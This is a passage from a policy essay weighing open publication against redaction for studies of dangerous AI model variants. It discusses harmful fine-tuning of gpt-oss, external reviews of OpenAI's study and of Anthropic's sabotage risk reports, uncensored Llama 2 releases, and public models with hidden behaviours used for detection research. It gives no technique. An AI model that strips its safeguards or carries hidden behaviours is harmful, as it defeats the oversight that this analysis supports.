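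How well the norm fits a dangerous variant depends on whether the model is closed or open. If researchers find a way to make a closed model harmful through a company's fine-tuning service, they can tell the company before they publish so that it can change the service, much as they would with an ordinary software flaw. The norm fails for open weights, which come with "no undo button", in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The developer can release a safer model later, but the copies people have already downloaded will remain as easy to fine-tune as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

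Defenders could still respond in other ways, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, but these measures take longer than a software update and involve many more organisations. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They based this early 2020 conclusion on arguments and examples, and did not measure how often it happens. They also left out benefits unrelated to security, so a paper that does security more harm than good may still be worth publishing.

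### The case for openness

People who favour open publication have good answers to much of this. One is that a company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding that the release is safe. When it reports that its own harmful version performed poorly, readers must repeat the work or improve on it to learn whether the model was weak or the company did not try very hard, and redaction prevents them from doing either.

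Outside review led to changes in the gpt-oss study. METR asked for further checks on one biology test, whose earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. But the reviewers had only a one-hour session with the study team, and OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. Open publication lets anyone look for mistakes for as long as they like, including people no company would think to invite. The botulinum papers, by contrast, withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, which made a false claim harder to correct.

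Private access can also lead reviewers to question a company's published judgement. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read a private version of the company's report. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic also shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Advocates of openness can fairly ask why a judgement of public importance should depend on which reviewers a company chooses to give access.

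Openness can also help people develop defences sooner. The team behind Grover argued that people could prepare for machine-written fake news only by studying a system that produced it, and that attackers would easily build their own anyway. When Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, and his team released a text generator, he similarly wrote that researchers need access to such tools to expose malicious uses and guard against them. Sheshadri and colleagues' models with hidden behaviours are a clearer example. Because they are public, any team with a new way of finding hidden behaviour can test it on the same 56 models and compare its results with other teams'.

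Secrecy often fails. Gopal and colleagues report that somebody published an uncensored version of the smallest Llama 2 model within two days of its release, which other researchers could not prevent by keeping their own versions private. Secrecy can even favour attackers, who are free to use whatever they find while defenders wait for permission to read the details. Gidney reached a similar view about Google's quantum circuits.

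Openness also helps with accountability. Shevlane and Dafoe, despite their doubts, acknowledge that it lets outsiders see what projects laboratories are running, which people need to know to hold those laboratories responsible. If the field gets used to redaction for safety, any company can cite safety as a respectable reason to hide things that are merely embarrassing or valuable.

These arguments support some kinds of disclosure better than others. The need for checking is a strong reason to show a recipe to outsiders, but not necessarily to the public. The gpt-oss reviewers found a real problem while bound by a confidentiality agreement. The argument about defences depends on how well they work. When Grover's team used its detector to filter out fake articles, those that got through were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. Secrecy has failed for cheap, popular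 modifications such as uncensored chat models, but this is weaker evidence that it would fail for a specialised variant that takes experts and a seven-figure budget to make.

Some of what companies withhold would be of little use to attackers. For example, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding that a model has High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not say what they were or how it had chosen them. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing the thresholds, but without them nobody outside the company can tell how close the harmful version of gpt-oss came to High capability.
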